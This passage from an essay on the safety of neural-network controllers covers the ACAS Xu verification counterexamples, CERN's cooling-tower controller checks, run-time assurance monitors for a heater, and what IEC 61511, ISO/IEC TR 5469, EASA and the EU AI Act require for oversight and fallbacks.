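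In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) worked backward from every possible near-collision, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation. They calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and checked whether the networks would have given the advice that led there. They repeated this until no earlier position was possible or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, the distance at which the system starts to operate. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded the positions, speeds and angles before passing them to the networks.

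They assumed, in the system's favour, that the sensors were perfect, the aircraft turned immediately, and the other aircraft flew straight at a constant speed. Even so, they found near-collisions within a minute, both with the rounded networks and with the originals. In one case the aircraft was already moving away from the other's path, and the system turned it back into danger.

Bak and Tran proved safety for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but only for a version of the networks with rounded inputs. They checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. At 964 feet per second, just below the proven range, they found a case in which the original networks led to a near-collision.

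Ordinary simulation would probably have missed that case. Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters in which the aircraft changed relative height, as they did in that case. The batches averaged 0.07 near-collisions each, and none of the near-collisions involved an aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second.

An explanation would probably not have helped the remote pilot in these encounters. Even with an accurate account of why the network preferred a left turn, the pilot might not have known that the turn would end in a near-collision a minute later. The counterexamples from the attempted proof were much more useful to engineers, because they helped explain what went wrong. In one of them, the advice changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near-collision, just as the measured angle to the other aircraft jumped from −180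 to +180 degrees. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

### CERN's cooling towers

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has tried verification on an industrial process, the cooling towers that supply cold water to the Large Hadron Collider. The controller has to keep the water within strict temperature limits while using little energy. MPC can do this well, but it needs more memory and computing power than a programmable logic controller (PLC), the rugged computer that runs industrial equipment, can easily provide. Engineers therefore trained a network to imitate the MPC. The network takes three temperatures as inputs, has four hidden layers of eight neurons, and outputs a fan speed and one of three operating modes.

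Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of neural networks meets PLC code*, checked an early version. The network could reach the different modes and fan speeds, as intended, and one of its calculations could never overflow. Three other properties failed:

- In ventilation mode, the fan should run at 60 to 100% of its full speed, but the network sometimes chose a speed outside this range.
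- If all the temperatures rise, a tower in ventilation mode should stay in it, but sometimes the network changed the mode.
- A small change in the inputs sometimes changed the mode.

The last result isn't necessarily a fault, because any controller with several modes has to switch between them somewhere. The fan-speed failure was real, and the researchers reproduced it in a PLC simulator. One line of code could prevent it by raising any lower speed to 60%.

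The network was small enough that exhaustive testing also worked. The researchers rounded the temperatures to a tenth of a degree, which left 273,921 combinations, and tested all of them in 288 seconds. A general verifier for PLC programs took 2,469 seconds to check the fan speed alone. But exhaustive testing soon becomes impractical as inputs are added. Three more inputs with the same ranges would increase the time from 288 seconds to about two and a half years.

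None of these checks shows that the water stays within its temperature limits, which also depends on the towers and the weather. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues left that question to future work. *Functional Safety, Formal methods and Neural Networks at BE-ICS* (Fink and Fernández Adiego, 2023) describes the network as "NOT DEPLOYED YET", so the case provides no evidence about operators. Verification did, however, find faults in a draft controller before anyone had to supervise it.

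CERN has also applied formal verification to conventional safety programs. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (2025) describes its work for GSI, a German research centre, on a program that keeps people out of areas exposed to particle beams. The program has too many possible configurations to test them all. Verification revealed places where it didn't match its requirements, which the developers corrected. Writing the requirements in formal terms also made them less ambiguous. Most plants may do better to verify a safety program like this than a neural controller, because the safety program has a much simpler job and people's lives depend on it directly.

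### Run-time assurance

Engineers can also leave the network unverified and check each of its actions before the plant carries it out. In *run-time assurance*, a simple monitor tracks the plant and replaces the network's action when the plant nears a limit. Google's constraint checks worked similarly in its data centres.

For the standing water in the tank, the monitor could use this rule:

if T + 0.01u ≤ 75, apply u; otherwise, turn off the heater

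Suppose the water is at 74.5 °C and the network, given a state unlike any in its training, proposes 100 kilowatts of heating. The monitor calculates that this would bring the water to 75.5 °C, so it turns off the heater. The monitor would have allowed the same action at 73 °C.

The safety proof for this arrangement takes two lines. If the monitor allows the action, the next temperature is at most 75 °C, because the monitor has just checked this. If the monitor blocks the action, the heater is off and the water gets no warmer. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so it holds for a network of any size, which is a large advantage over verifying the network itself.

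The assumptions remain, however, and the monitor can't protect the tank when they are false:

- If someone enters the limit as 85 instead of 75, the monitor will enforce 85.
- If the thermometer reads ten degrees too low, the monitor will let the water reach 85 °C while the display shows 75.
- If the tank holds 500 litres instead of 1,500, full power warms the water by almost three degrees a minute. At 73.5 °C, the monitor expects 74.5 and allows it, but the water reaches more than 76.
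- If the heater's switch sticks, the command to turn it off has no effect.

The independent switch from the first example would still help in all four cases if it has its own correct limit, its own thermometer and a separate way to cut the power. A monitor that shares the controller's sensors can add to the independent safety layer but cannot replace it. At Yokkaichi, the interlocks stayed on alongside the limits on the learned controller.

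The monitor also has to act early enough. If the heating element stays hot after it is switched off and warms the water by another two degrees, a monitor that waits until the water reaches 75 °C acts too late. In general, the monitor should allow an action only if the fallback could still keep the plant safe afterwards. For a process that generates its own heat, engineers may need to design and verify a fairly complicated fallback.

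Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) note in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* that switching from an AI system to a traditional one at a safety threshold works for many kinds of system but limits what the AI can do. If a plant runs most efficiently close to a limit, a cautiously set monitor will keep it away from that point. In a bad case, the monitor would intervene so often that the fallback would in effect be controlling the plant.

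Monitors are also weak because they lack ground truth while a system is running, according to *Science of Safe AI*. This matters little for a tank, where the monitor needs only a temperature and a limit, but a car's monitor would have to know whether the object ahead really is a pedestrian. The Uber software in Tempe got this wrong, and a monitor that relied on the same classification would have made the same mistake.

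Run-time assurance makes some explanations easier, though it doesn't remove the need for them. When the monitor steps in, the control-room display can show that the heater is off because 100 kilowatts would have heated the water to 75.5 °C. An operator can check this in seconds. The display doesn't explain why the network proposed 100 kilowatts, and an engineer should find out why if this keeps happening.

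### What the standards and laws ask for

IEC 61511, the main safety standard for the process industries, covers safety instrumented systems, such as the tank's separate thermometer and switch. Engineers assess each hazard, decide how much the safety system has to reduce the risk, and then show that it does. They express the required reduction as a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. At level 2, for example, the system may fail at most once in every 100 times the plant needs it.

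Fink and Fernández Adiego's slides include a calculation that combines the failure probabilities of relays, input cards and other parts into a probability of 0.0057, or about one in 175, that the whole safety system fails. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for a neural network from its individual neurons. According to Fink and colleagues, IEC 61511 "does not consider the use of neural networks" for safety instrumented systems.

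The standard doesn't forbid a neural controller in the ordinary control layer, but it requires the safety system to be sufficiently independent of the controller. Engineers can credit the ordinary control system with no more than a tenfold reduction in risk. The standard doesn't require the controller to explain its actions.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, directly addresses AI in safety functions. As a technical report, it gives advice rather than requirements. It classifies systems by how they use AI and by how well existing safety methods apply to them. Explainability is one of several properties it lists for engineers to consider, and its suggestions include having a conventional component supervise the AI or take over from it. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, TS 22440, that would turn some of the advice into requirements.

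Fink and colleagues report that TR 5469 and two related documents, ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles and ISO/IEC 24029 for the robustness of neural networks, recommend formal methods for high-risk systems. In the workflow they describe, a safety engineer identifies what must not happen, a control engineer turns this into a limit, and a specialist in formal methods turns the limit into a formula. They add that people from different fields often misunderstand one another in this process. A proof can't detect the resulting errors, because a verifier can prove a formula that doesn't express what the safety engineer meant.

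Explanation has a larger role in aviation. The European regulator, EASA, published guidance on machine learning in 2024 and proposed formal specifications based on it in November 2025. The guidance separates explanations for developers and investigators from *operational explainability*, which is for the people using the system. These users should receive "understandable, reliable and relevant information" about how the system produces its results, at a suitable time and level of detail. These requirements are close to two of Naagarajan's demands, faithfulness and latency.

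The amount of explanation EASA expects depends on the person's role. At level 1, the AI assists a person, who makes the decisions. Level 2 is human–AI teaming, which EASA divides into cooperation, where the AI carries out tasks under the person's direction, and collaboration, where the two work on a problem together and can share decisions. Level 3 is advanced automation, with little or no human supervision. Explanation during operation matters most when a person and the AI have to agree on what to do. If developers cannot explain the AI's behaviour well enough, EASA expects other measures to reduce the remaining risk, such as monitoring or a backup.

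Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems "can be effectively overseen by natural persons". As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, interpret its output correctly, and watch for automation bias. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" the output and to stop the system safely. Article 15 requires robustness and lists "backup or fail-safe plans" as one way to achieve it.

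The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's "digital omnibus" amendments postpone it to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The list includes safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It doesn't include greenhouses or distillation columns, although AI used as a safety component in pressure equipment, for example, could still fall under the later date.

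The December 2025 guidance from CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partner agencies is voluntary. It advises plants to keep a fallback and manual skills, and not to let AI such as large language models make safety decisions. It leaves people responsible for safety. The risks it lists include poor explainability, changes in a model's accuracy over time, and extra mental load for operators.

| | Explanation | A person able to intervene | Independent protection |
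|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61511 | Not required of the controller | Manual shutdown | The main requirement |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | One property to consider | One property to consider | Suggested |
| EASA guidance | Expected where users need it | Depends on the level | Expected where other assurance falls short |
| EU AI Act | Overseers must be able to interpret the output | Required | Suggested, as a backup |
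| December 2025 guidance | Its absence is a risk to manage | Advised | Advised, as a fallback |

None of the five ranks explanation first. Article 14 mentions understanding before intervention, but this is mostly an understanding of what the system can and can't do. Training can provide that without an explanation of each decision, so the order differs from Naagarajan's despite the resemblance.

The differences mostly follow from the operator's job. EASA asks for the most explanation because it has in mind a pilot or air traffic controller who decides together with the AI. The AI Act relies heavily on the person in charge. Experiments on supervision support its warning about automation bias, but a warning doesn't make anyone better at catching errors.

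IEC 61511 requires a safety system that works even when the controller is wrong and nobody in the control room understands why. Liu and Xu are right that operators need to understand a controller to correct many of its mistakes, especially those that no one wrote a limit for. But in a plant where a mistake can kill someone, it would be reckless to rely on that understanding for known hazards that a separate thermometer and switch can handle.
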